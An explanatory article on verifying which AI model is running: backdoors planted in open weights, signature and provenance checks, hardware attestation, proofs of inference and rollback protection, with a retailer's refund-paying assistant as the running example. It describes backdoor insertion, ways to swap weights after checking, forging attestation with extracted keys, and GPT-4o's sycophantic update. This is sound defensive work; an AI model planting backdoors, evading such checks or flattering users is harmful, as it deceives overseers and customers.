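At 2 bytes per parameter, the attack on Qwen changed about 66 MB of the model's 352 GB. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks the model's files against a manifest signed by the publisher, and it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. The check has to cover the whole model, because the attack altered only the parameters that feed the lookup table's contents into the rest of the model. A check of the table alone would have accepted the altered copy.

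Fogel and colleagues point out that their program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. For S3, the outcome depends on when someone adds the backdoor:

| When the backdoor enters | Signature check | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| In the base model, before the retailer downloads it | Passes | Passes: the record lists the faulty base accurately |
| In the conversations, before training | Passes | Passes: the record contains the digest of the poisoned data |
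| In the weights, between training and signing | Passes | Fails: the weights no longer match the training record |
| In the weights, after signing | Fails | Fails |

The provenance record is most useful in the third case, where the signature alone would mislead. The first case is a realistic danger because a new owner's training may not remove an old backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived further fine-tuning, and others in which backdoors passed between models through distillation.

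It also matters whose signature the retailer requires. An attacker can download Qwen, add a backdoor and sign the result as a "faster version" under a new name. The signature will be valid, so the retailer will catch the change only if it insists on Alibaba's signature or compares the files with Alibaba's digests.

Fingerprints are unlikely to reveal this attack. They are designed to survive fine-tuning, which usually changes far more of the model than the attack did, so the altered copy would probably still match Qwen. However, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports no test of whether provenance tools miss every edit of this kind.

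Finding a backdoor that was there before signing requires examining the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this. Models with a backdoor activated by a trigger in the input tend to memorise the examples used to plant it, so the scanner can often extract parts of those examples. The trigger also produces unusual patterns in the model's attention (how it weighs different parts of its input) and in its output. The scanner tests suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

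Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). It might therefore do worse on BadEngram, which makes the model comply with many different requests. A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

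### Provenance before behaviour

A verified model can still be dangerous, so the retailer needs testing as well as verification. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, reported by Help Net Security, recommends verifying first: "establish provenance before behavior". According to the guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model comes without a signature, the companies want the buyer to record its integrity as an open risk.

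The order makes sense because test results apply only to the files tested. If the retailer spends a month testing S3 and then serves weights with a different digest, it has learned very little about the model its customers are using. BadEngram supports this order because the altered Qwen passed the kind of test most buyers would run but failed a digest check that takes minutes.

The guidance treats provenance as insufficient on its own and also recommends filtering requests and answers, limiting access, human oversight, and monitoring for new attacks after deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others for testing models and reducing the risks the tests find.

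### Finding when a fault entered

Stored snapshots also help when verification and testing have both failed. The retailer logged the conversations in which S3 paid false refunds, so it can replay them on earlier versions with a dummy refund tool.

The retailer first needs to know which component caused the false refunds, because the weights, index and customer notes all changed between S2 and S3. It can run S3's weights with S2's index and notes. If the false refunds continue, the new weights are the likely cause. If the original base model makes the same mistake with the same prompt, the fault may have existed before the fine-tune, and the retailer also needs to check the French version it trained from the same base.

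If the fault did enter during the fine-tune, the retailer can narrow down when. Suppose it saved the weights 32 times during training, using about 4.5 TB of storage. The retailer tests the save halfway through, then searches the first half if that save is faulty and the second half if it isn't, halving the range again each round. Five rounds of testing are enough to find the two neighbouring saves between which the fault appeared.

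Each round needs enough trials because the model's answers are partly random. If a faulty version pays a false refund in 20% of trials, it will pass ten trials about 11% of the time (0.8^10). With 30 trials, that falls to about 1 in 800. The search also relies on the fault persisting once it appears. If the error rate rose gradually from 2% to 20% over the whole run, the search would find only the point where it crossed the retailer's chosen threshold.

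The training record then links the weights to the data. If the retailer trained on 160,000 conversations in two passes, training processed 320,000 conversations, counting repeats, or 10,000 between one save and the next. With the seed and the position in the data, the retailer can identify those 10,000 and have people read them.

A quicker method for an edit like BadEngram's is to compare the altered weights with a clean copy, which would show that only six blocks of numbers had changed. This wouldn't work on S3, which came from a full fine-tune.

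An engineer who planted the fault might replace some of the saved weights to make the fault seem to come from the base model. If an outside witness received the digest of each save at the time, the replacements won't match those digests. But nobody can start the search until the fault has appeared at least once, because a backdoored model passes every test that doesn't include its trigger.

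## How to tell that the signed model is the one running

On 6 April the retailer's deployment script hashed S3's 140 weight files, found that they matched the signed manifest and logged the result. Suppose one of the retailer's ten servers then loaded its weights from a local cache that still held S2, the previous version. Customers who reached that server would get answers from S2, even though the log lists S3 and every signature and provenance record is genuine. An attacker could cause a similar mismatch by changing a file after the script has checked it.

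### The gap between checking and loading

Model files can change after they are checked but before they are loaded, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Hashing 140 GB on one core takes about 7 minutes, so the first file is open to changes for nearly that long before the check ends. The inference software then reads the files again to load them. Hashing on 32 cores takes only 16 seconds, but that barely helps, because an attacker's program can wait for the check to finish and then change the files, much as the tool in the SolarWinds attack waited for a build to start.

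The loader can avoid this problem by reading each file only once. It copies a 1 GB piece into memory, hashes that copy, compares the digest with the manifest and passes on the same copy. Later changes to the disk don't affect what runs.

On a GPU server, the copy still has to get from main memory to the GPUs. The retailer's 140 GB won't fit in the 80 GB of a common data-centre GPU, so the loader splits the weights between several GPUs. It often also rearranges the numbers to suit the chips. The bytes in GPU memory then differ from those in the files, and the manifest has no digests for them. Ordinary software splits and copies the weights, and whoever controls that software can substitute other weights on the way. The weights may then stay in the GPUs for weeks, and over a connection that can carry 100 GB in 3 seconds, copying in an edit the size of BadEngram's (66 MB) would take about 2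 milliseconds.

The retailer can hash the weights again on the GPUs if its manifest also lists the expected digest of each GPU's share. Some chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, offer a confidential mode that encrypts data sent to the GPU and prevents the host's software from accessing the GPU's memory. An outside auditor has to trust the retailer's claim that it did any of this, unless the hardware reports it.

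### Attestation step by step

On a server with a trusted platform module (TPM), the report works like this:

1. **Measure the start-up software.** Each program hashes the next one before starting it and extends a TPM register (one of the chip's running totals) with the digest.
2. **Measure the model.** The loader hashes the weights as it loads them and extends a separate register with the result.
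3. **Challenge.** The auditor sends a nonce, so that the server can't replay an old reply.
4. **Sign.** The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with its attestation key. The signed message is called a quote.
5. **Compare.** The auditor checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate that links the key to the TPM's maker. The auditor then works out from the signed manifest what the registers should contain and compares the values.

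When a trusted execution environment (TEE) is used, the processor measures the code that starts inside it and signs a report of that measurement. The code can add a short value to the report, such as a digest of the weights combined with the nonce.

If the retailer skips step 2, the rest can work perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model. Weights are data, and the loader reads them long after the machine has started. Two servers with the same software and different models would look like this, with invented values:

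| Register | Server running S1 | Server running S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, operating system and loader | 6f20... | 6f20... |
| Weights, if the loader measures them | d41b... | 88c7... |

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) covers signed records of what an AI agent did and who authorised it. The agent's own software writes those records, so someone could swap the model and the records would still be well formed and correctly signed. Sokolov therefore combines the digest of each recorded outcome with a nonce from the verifier and puts the result into a TPM quote. One register holds a digest that represents the model, though he points out that not every deployment measures its model.

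Sokolov tried four cases:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected registers, fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the register is wrong |
| An old quote, replayed in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome, presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

All four came out as he had designed. But the TPM was a software emulator, the "model" was a placeholder digest not computed from any model file, and the verifier did not check the manufacturer's certificates. The experiment is evidence that the steps work together, but, as Sokolov says, it provides no evidence about real hardware.

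The second row also depends on the loader reporting the correct digest, because a TPM accepts whatever digest it receives. The auditor has to recognise the loader from the start-up measurements and confirm from its source code that it hashes exactly the bytes it loads. Even then, the measurement may be three weeks older than the nonce, and it would not reveal changes made to GPU memory after it was taken.

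### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

Attestation can also prevent the wrong machine from running the model. The developer encrypts the weights, and a server gives the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes this for models that vendors ship to customers' devices. The device's secure hardware produces an attestation report, and the vendor's licensing server verifies it through the manufacturer's certificates. The server returns the key in a form that only that device can decrypt. The device loads the weights without writing them to disk unencrypted, and a thief who copies the encrypted files to another computer can't use them.

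The manufacturer's certificates prove that the device is genuine, but a genuine device can run altered software. The licensing server should compare the measured software with an approved list before it releases a key. If the approved software also rejects any weights that don't match the signed manifest, this removes much of the opportunity to change the weights between checking and loading.

It doesn't show which machine answered a customer. The retailer could load S3 on an approved server, leave that server idle, and answer customers with a cheaper model on another server.

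Under the same proposal, a digest check can fail even when the device has updated correctly. To save bandwidth, the vendor sends only the weights that have changed by more than a threshold, typically 0.0001. The device keeps its old values for the rest, so its updated model differs slightly from the vendor's and has a completely different digest. For the check to pass, the vendor would have to apply the same update to its copy of the old version and publish the digest of the result.

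### A certificate for every answer

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes linking each answer to a particular model by having the device issue a certificate with every response. The certificate covers the time, the digests of the question and the answer, the digest of the weight manifest, the device's identifier, the quantization level and the version of the inference software. The TPM signs all this in a quote, and each certificate links to the previous one.

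An auditor verifies a certificate in five steps:

1. Check that the TPM's own certificate leads back to its manufacturer.
2. Check the signature on the quote.
3. Compare the registers with the values expected for an approved system image.
4. Compare the manifest's digest with the one that the model's developer published.
5. Hash the answer and compare the digest with the one in the certificate.

A customer who disputes a refused refund could keep the certificate with the answer, and the retailer could not later claim that the assistant had said something else. The certificate is weaker evidence of which model produced the answer. The inference software passes the digests of the manifest and the answer to the TPM, which signs them without checking whether the manifest's weights were in use. Step 3 must therefore cover the inference software, and that software must measure what it loads, for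 a match in step 4 to be evidence that the signed model was running.

The quote's field for outside data normally carries the verifier's nonce. Here it carries the record, and none of the record's listed contents comes from outside the device, so the date depends on the device's own clock. Sokolov's method of hashing the record and a nonce together would fix that.

The quantization field may also be too simple. In the same proposal, a device that overheats switches to fewer bits per weight between batches of work. A long answer could begin at 8 bits and end at 4, but its certificate can record only one level.

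### Attacks on the hardware

All of these schemes fail if somebody extracts the attestation key. In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person who can open the server can do this. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. In the TEEs they attacked, the same data written to the same address always produced the same encrypted result. Two of the teams worked out the signing key by comparing these results while the processor was signing. The equipment cost around $1,000 or less. One of the attacks, TEE.fail, worked on current server memory (DDR5) and against both Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

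Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report that any software they choose is running on a protected machine, even if no such machine exists. TEE.fail also used stolen processor keys to bypass the protection on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100's confidential mode also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's replies are consistent with their earlier documentation, but they do not address the case that matters most to an auditor, where the suspect owns the servers.

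Attestation is still useful against other threats. It detects mistakes, such as an engineer loading the wrong version or a cache that nobody cleared. A hacker who controls the operating system remotely can't put a circuit board under the memory modules, and would have to find a flaw in the TEE's software or a remote way to extract its secrets. A retailer that rents servers from a large cloud company may reasonably believe that the company won't dismantle them on its behalf.

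A large AI company that runs its own data centres could extract a signing key from one of its servers in an afternoon. Its auditor would therefore also need physical safeguards, such as a register of approved machines, seals on the cabinets and unannounced visits. The register matters because a key stolen from a single forgotten server is enough to forge reports about any model.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that GPU attestation also ties the operator to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This limits its use for a company that serves one model on several kinds of chip.

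### FlashProve: a proof without trusted hardware

In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced an answer without trusting any chip's report. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) says Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters.

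The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a digest, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them, but it also lets the provider prove statements about them. To prove that an answer came from those weights, the provider computes the model's intermediate results, commits to them too, and then must pass random tests on the whole calculation.

A random test can catch a wrong calculation without repeating it. Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, so take a small one:

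```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Suppose a cheating provider claims that the last entry is 51. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies B by (1, 3) to get (23, 31), then A by (23, 31) to get (85, 193). The provider's false answer times (1, 3) is (85, 196), which doesn't match, so the verifier rejects it. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this check takes about 1/2,700 as many multiplications as the full calculation. The provider must commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose an error that cancels out.

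In this example the verifier sees both matrices, which a company with secret weights would not allow. FlashProve therefore encodes the numbers with a Reed-Solomon code, which treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so if the list is twice as long as the data, changing a single weight changes at least half of the list. The provider commits to the list with a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal a few randomly chosen entries. Checking forty entries would miss a change of that size about once in a trillion attempts (1/2^40). The full protocol also has to show that the committed list comes from a low-degree polynomial, and it adds random masks so that the provider can reveal entries without exposing anything about the weights.

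The masks support a limited number of proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, puts the limit at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, consistent with Help Net Security's figure of roughly 16 million. After reaching the limit, the provider has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes.

### What a FlashProve proof costs and covers

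According to Help Net Security, a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The customer doesn't need a GPU but must download the 6.5 MB commitment. On one H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second, or one such request every 9 seconds.

The overhead per GPU was about 72 times across runs and about 94 times under the heaviest load. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, processing prompts for the same model on eight H100s. Song reports 71 to 93 times. Writing an answer takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the multiple would be lower if the baseline were a company's whole workload.

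These figures are much better than some earlier claims. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token on one processor core, for a model with only 8 billion parameters, but doesn't describe its experimental setup. Proving every answer with FlashProve would still be far too expensive for the retailer. Proving one stored request in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the GPU time spent on prompts. If an auditor chose those requests at random, the retailer would not know in advance which answers it would have to prove.

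Such a check is more likely to expose a substituted model if it covers more tokens. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one, the token that the model rates most probable after the given text. Suppose a cheaper model would choose the same token 90% of the time. Checking one token would expose the substitution in one request out of ten, while checking 50 would expose it 99.5% of the time if each token were an independent test. A single token is a poor default for an audit, because checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

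FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply the provider has cut short as a valid shorter reply. Ticong also warns that a customer must get the model's commitment from a trusted party other than the service being checked. Signed snapshots could supply that commitment. If the retailer puts it in S3's manifest before signing and logging the manifest, the auditor can take the commitment from the log, and the retailer can't substitute a different model's commitment after a complaint.

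The team has checked the mathematics more than the software. It used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* says Anthropic hasn't announced plans to deploy the system in its own products.

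### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve proves a calculation in whole numbers, but companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. Changing the order of the additions changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model ranks higher. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original rank different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

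These small differences add up over a whole answer. If each token has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in a thousand times (0.932^100). Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest retailer that served S3 in the usual way would therefore fail a strict check on almost every answer, and its auditor could not distinguish it from a dishonest one. FlashProve has an optional policy that tolerates some deviations, but passing it doesn't establish how the text was produced.

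The retailer could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to its customers. *Sable* takes this approach. It also covers more of the reply than FlashProve does, including every generated token, where the model stopped, and random sampling from a fixed seed. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which is a little under half the size of the retailer's model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof is about 141 MB. It doesn't hide the weights, which would leak after roughly 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open-weight models.

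Customers would get a slightly worse assistant. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by less than two percentage points. The retailer would record the integer version in the manifest like any other quantized copy and would have to repeat its refund tests on it.

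Song thinks providers should not have to change the model they serve. *FlashProve-Next* leaves the floating-point service unchanged and records intermediate results as it runs. The provider later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation were correct to within normal rounding error. Each proof starts from the block's recorded inputs, so errors don't build up across blocks.

The guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Song argues that this is acceptable because realistic cheating, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, makes every block wrong. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. The tests so far are mostly on small models. A proof for a model with 0.6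 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time with a reduced set of 153 samples. Part of the argument that this version hides the weights is still unresolved.

An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights can rerun the request instead of relying on these proofs. Floating-point results are repeatable bit for bit if the auditor uses the same type of chip, software versions, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For sampled answers, the auditor also needs the state of the random number generator when the answer began. Most of this is already in S3's manifest. The batch size and the generator's state change from moment to moment and can't be reconstructed later, so the retailer has to log them with each answer, which takes a few bytes.

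## How to return to an earlier version without letting an attacker do the same

On 4 May the retailer's investigators trace the false refunds to S3's new weights, and the retailer wants to return to S2. It still has the files, and S2's signature is still valid. But S3's signature will also stay valid after the retailer withdraws S3, and a fraudster who has been collecting €50 refunds wants S3 to keep running. If the servers accept any properly signed snapshot, both the retailer and the fraudster can restore an old version, and accepting only the newest snapshot would block them both.

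### Counters that only go up

The strictest defence uses a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that software can raise but never lower. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how earlier security systems use one to protect a program whose files are on a disk that an attacker may control:

1. After each change, the program hashes its files and combines the digests into one digest for the whole state.
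2. It joins that digest to the counter's new value and signs the result. The signed value is called a seal.
3. Whenever it reads its files back, it checks the seal's signature and compares the number in the seal with the hardware counter. It stops if they differ.

The counter increases by one with each release, so it stands at 3 once S3 is live. If an attacker copies S2's files and seal back onto the disk, the program finds a 2 instead of a 3 and stops. It also stops if the retailer's own engineer does the same on 4 May.

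The engineer could get round this by submitting S2's files as new, and the program would seal them as version 4. But the seal would not show that version 4 is old content, or why somebody wanted it back. The engineer also has to choose the old version from a list, and the current seal covers only the current files. An attacker who controls the storage can supply an out-of-date list together with the genuine seal from that time. A version the retailer has since withdrawn as unsafe will then look available. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack.

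### The Update Framework's version and expiry rules

The Update Framework protects people who download software, who may have no hardware counter. The publisher signs lists of the files it offers, with their digests, and a short timestamp file that leads to the newest lists. All of these have a version number and an expiry date. The downloader's software (the client) remembers the last versions it accepted and follows these rules:

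| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A timestamp file with a lower version number than the last one | Stops and reports a possible rollback attack |
| A timestamp file with the same version number | Keeps what it has, since nothing has changed |
| A newer timestamp file that leads to an older list, or to a set with a list missing | Stops and reports the failure |
| A newer timestamp file that has expired | Stops and reports a possible freeze attack |
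| Newer, unexpired files signed with enough of the right keys | Accepts them |

The expiry date limits how long an attacker can hide an update. If the timestamp file expires after one day, a shop till that an attacker has cut off from new versions will detect the problem within a day, provided its clock is right.

These version numbers belong to the lists, not the files on them. Lukas Puehringer confirms in *Clarification on tuf regarding repo and versioning* (2020), a thread on the project's mailing list, that the framework is "oblivious" to the files' own versions. An honest publisher can therefore go back to S2 by signing a new list, with a higher number, that offers S2's files, which an attacker without the keys can't do. This is more flexible than a bare counter, but the client has no built-in way to tell that the new list offers old files.

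Uptane, a version of the framework for cars, is stricter because it also gives each software image a release counter. To reinstall an older image on purpose, the carmaker has to raise that image's counter in new metadata signed with keys it keeps offline. *Exceptional operations*, a guide to running Uptane, describes this as more cumbersome but recommends it as more secure.

An attacker can use strict version rules against the publisher. In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, someone who briefly controls the signing keys issues a list with an enormous version number, such as 4 billion. After the publisher recovers the keys, clients refuse its genuine version 13 because it looks like a rollback. To fix this, the publisher replaces the keys for the timestamp file or for the index of lists, and clients then delete the version numbers they have stored for those files. Only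 the root keys, which the publisher should keep offline, can authorize the replacement.

The software also has to implement these rules correctly. According to Vulners' *OSV:CVE-2022-29173*, the rollback check in go-tuf, a Go implementation of the framework, compared new version numbers with zero instead of with the last number it had accepted, so it always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed this. A retailer that relies on such a check should periodically try to roll back its own test server and confirm that the attempt fails.

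### REBOUND: rolling back by moving forward

Burke and colleagues built REBOUND to allow deliberate returns to earlier versions while blocking rollback attacks. Every change goes through a reference monitor, a small trusted service that runs in isolation from the application, for example in a TEE. The monitor checks each request against the operator's policy and has the hardware seal the result.

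The monitor maintains three sets of records. The version map lists the digest of every version of every object, such as the weights or the prompt, and which version is current. The snapshot registry lists named snapshots and the versions they contain. The audit log lists each request, the reason for it and the outcome, and can include who made it. Each set is an append-only Merkle tree, and the monitor combines their three roots (‖ again means joining end to end):

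```
R    = H( map root ‖ registry root ‖ log root )
seal = Seal( R, c )        c = the counter's value
```

The records can sit on storage an attacker controls, because the monitor checks every entry it reads against the latest R. An out-of-date list of versions fails that check, so the second-order attack fails.

To return to an earlier version, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It writes an intent to the log: who is asking, for which version, and why.
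2. It checks the approvals and makes sure that nobody has barred the version.
3. It checks the old version's digest against R.
4. It adds a *new* version to the map, with the next counter value as its number, the old digest, and a pointer to the version it came from.
5. It writes a completion to the log.
6. It computes the new R, has the hardware seal it with the next counter value, saves everything and raises the counter.

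The old content comes back as the newest version, so the counter never has to go down.

REBOUND withdraws a version by adding an entry, called a tombstone, that makes it ineligible for rollback. If the monitor deleted the version's entry instead, nobody could later tell whether the operator had withdrawn the version or an attacker had hidden it.

### S4 replaces S3

Only the weights, the retrieval index and the customer notes changed between S2 and S3. The retailer wants to keep the current index and notes, so it only has to restore the weights. S4 therefore has S2's weights, prompt and settings, along with up-to-date databases. Here is the version map for the weights and the prompt, with invented digests:

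| Counter | Operation | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release S1 | Version 1: 7c1e... | Version 1: e660... |
| 2 | Release S2 | No change | Version 2: 3a7d... |
| 3 | Release S3 | Version 3: 5da3... | No change |
| 4 | Return to S2, as S4 | Version 4: 7c1e..., from version 1 | No change |
| 5 | Bar S3's weights | Version 3 barred | No change |

The last two operations add four entries to the audit log:

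```
4  intent      restore weights version 1
               requested by the release manager, two approvals
               reason: S3 refunds people who never ordered
4  completion  weights version 4 = 7c1e..., origin version 1

5  intent      bar weights version 3
               requested by the release manager, two approvals
               reason: S3 refunds people who never ordered
5  completion  weights version 3 barred
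```

An auditor can see from the origin pointer that version 4 is a deliberate return and not a new model. The retailer also adds S4 to its provenance chain after S3, so the chain still shows that S3 ran for four weeks.

REBOUND can bar either a named snapshot or individual versions. If the retailer barred only the name "S3", the weights inside it could still be restored individually. Burke and colleagues say that operators normally use one method, because supporting both requires extra consistency checks. The retailer therefore restores and bars individual versions.

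### Five ways to bring S3 back

The fraudster, perhaps with help from an employee, could now try any of the following:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the monitor to restore weights version 3 | Refused: the version is barred |
| Copy S3's files and its old seal back onto the disk | Refused: the seal contains a 3 and the counter reads 5 |
| Give the monitor an April copy of the version map, from before the bar | Refused: the old map doesn't match the current R |
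| Delete the bar from the current map | Refused: R changes, and the attacker can't make a new seal |
| Submit S3's weights as a new release | Accepted, unless the retailer's own policy prevents it |

The last attempt can work because a tombstone applies to a numbered version and not to its content. REBOUND's published procedure for new releases includes whatever policy checks the operator sets, but it doesn't mention comparing new digests with barred ones, so the retailer should add that comparison. It would stop an exact copy of S3, but the employee could change a single weight to get a new digest, and then only the people who approve releases could stop the altered copy. Burke and colleagues accept that insiders can misuse whatever authority they have, but they claim that an insider can't do so without leaving a record.

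Records of failed attempts are less secure. When the monitor refuses a request, the log has an intent with no completion, and no seal covers that intent until the next successful operation. An attacker who controls the storage might delete the intent before then. The retailer could close this gap by having the monitor seal refusals as well.

All these refusals depend on the hardware. Burke and colleagues assume that the TEE and the counter work correctly, and their attackers are a malicious cloud administrator and a corrupt insider. If the retailer itself is dishonest, it could open up a server and extract its keys. It could also run a second monitor with its own counter and show the auditor whichever history looked better. The auditor would need to know which counter is official and have an outside witness receive each new R.

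### Crashes at a chosen moment

An attacker who controls the machine can also cut its power at a chosen moment. Suppose the counter reads 4 and the monitor is preparing state 5, which will bar S3's weights. The attacker crashes the monitor halfway through, restarts it and crashes it again, hoping to get a half-finished state sealed as number 5. That state could, for example, restore a version before the monitor has checked whether that version is barred.

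REBOUND prevents this with a rule from an earlier system called Ariadne. After any crash, the monitor raises the counter by two, from 4 to 6, so nothing prepared for 5 can ever become current. It recovers the state from the last operation that has both an intent and a completion in the log, so each operation takes effect completely or not at all.

The rule leaves a gap in the numbering, which an auditor could mistake for a deleted record, so the retailer should log the crash. Burke and colleagues leave a harder problem for future work. After a crash, the storage may contain several possible states, or none that matches the counter, and an administrator must decide which one to trust.

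### What REBOUND costs

Burke and colleagues added REBOUND to GitLab CI, a system that automatically builds and releases software, and tried it on three projects. They ran each job ten times on a cloud machine with AMD's TEE switched on.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Build and release llama2.c (3,000 lines of code) or a 10-line program | Less than 1 second added |
| Build and release SQLite, a database (300,000 lines) | About 10 seconds added to 220, or less than 5% |
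| Roll back any of the three | Less than 1 second added, about 20 seconds in total |
| Look up one version after 100 releases of 25 objects | Less than 13 milliseconds |
| Reconstruct an object's full history after 100 releases | About 0.6 seconds |
| Update or restore one object after 100 releases | 0.5 to 1 second |

llama2.c runs language models, but the test covered its code. Burke and colleagues report no test on model weights. Large files should make little difference to the monitor itself, since it works with digests. If the retailer registered its 140 weight files as separate objects, a rollback could take up to 140 seconds at the measured rate. If it registered the root of their Merkle tree as one object, it would take about a second. Hashing 140 GB and loading it onto ten servers would take longer than either.

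Storage would grow much more. In the tests, a snapshot took up about 100 MB, and REBOUND kept the latest ten. Ten complete sets of the retailer's weights would take up 1.4 TB, though snapshots with identical weights can share a copy.

### When the old state includes a spent budget

Some state should never be rolled back, even if everyone is honest. *MammothDP*, the system for training decision trees on private data, adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's data were included. Every computation uses up part of a privacy budget, which limits how much the results can reveal in total. The program seals the model and the remaining budget together.

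A rollback attack reveals private data in a system that adds noise to its answers and tracks queries against a privacy budget. Suppose the true answer to a query is 40 and the noise typically moves it by about 10, so one answer reveals little. If an attacker runs the query 100 times with fresh noise, restoring the state from before the query each time, the average of the answers will typically be within about 1 of the truth (10/√100), but the budget will still show only one query.

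*MammothDP* prevents an attacker from returning to an earlier version by recording each input in a security chip before it starts to compute. An earlier system, ElephantDP, recorded the computation afterwards. An attacker could let ElephantDP compute, measure how long that took, kill it before it saved anything and start again. The timings leak information about the data, so the attacker could learn more with each run without using up any of the privacy budget. After a crash, *MammothDP* repeats only the last computation, with the same random seed, so the noise is the same and the attacker learns nothing new.

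Suppose a hospital using *MammothDP* finds that its newest model is faulty and wants last month's model back. The program won't allow this because it accepts an older state only to recover from a crash. Adding REBOUND's approvals wouldn't solve the problem. If the hospital restored the whole sealed state, even with every signature valid, it would regain privacy budget it had already used, and further queries could reveal more about patients than it had promised them.

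The hospital should restore the model and leave the budget at its current value. REBOUND could do this if the model and budget were separate objects and the policy never allowed anyone to restore the budget, but neither paper tests this combination. Similarly, if the retailer restored its customer notes from March, a customer who had used up a refund allowance in April could claim it again. Lists of revoked keys and barred versions must also never be restored to an earlier state.

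### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to the model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version.

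The return took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on 29 April that free users had gone back to the old version overnight and paying users would follow later that day. REBOUND's test programs took about 20 seconds to roll back. They were tiny programs on one machine, so the comparison is unfair, but it suggests that cryptographic checks would add very little time to a rollback on OpenAI's scale.

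For about two days, then, a user's answer could have come from the new model with its original prompt, the new model with the emergency prompt, or the old model. As with the staggered changes to Claude Code, an investigator would need a snapshot of each combination and a record of which users got each one.

Signed snapshots wouldn't have warned OpenAI about the fault, because the company released the update on purpose. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its early explanation is that several changes combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A record of each change would have helped OpenAI test them separately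 and in combination.

### What a rollback doesn't undo

OpenAI noted that many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If someone quit a job on Saturday because the model encouraged it, restoring the old version on Monday did not undo that decision.

The retailer has still lost the refunds that S3 paid. Its logs should show which snapshot handled each refund, so the retailer can list all those paid between 6 April and 4 May and have people review them. It may recover some of the money through its accounts department or the police.

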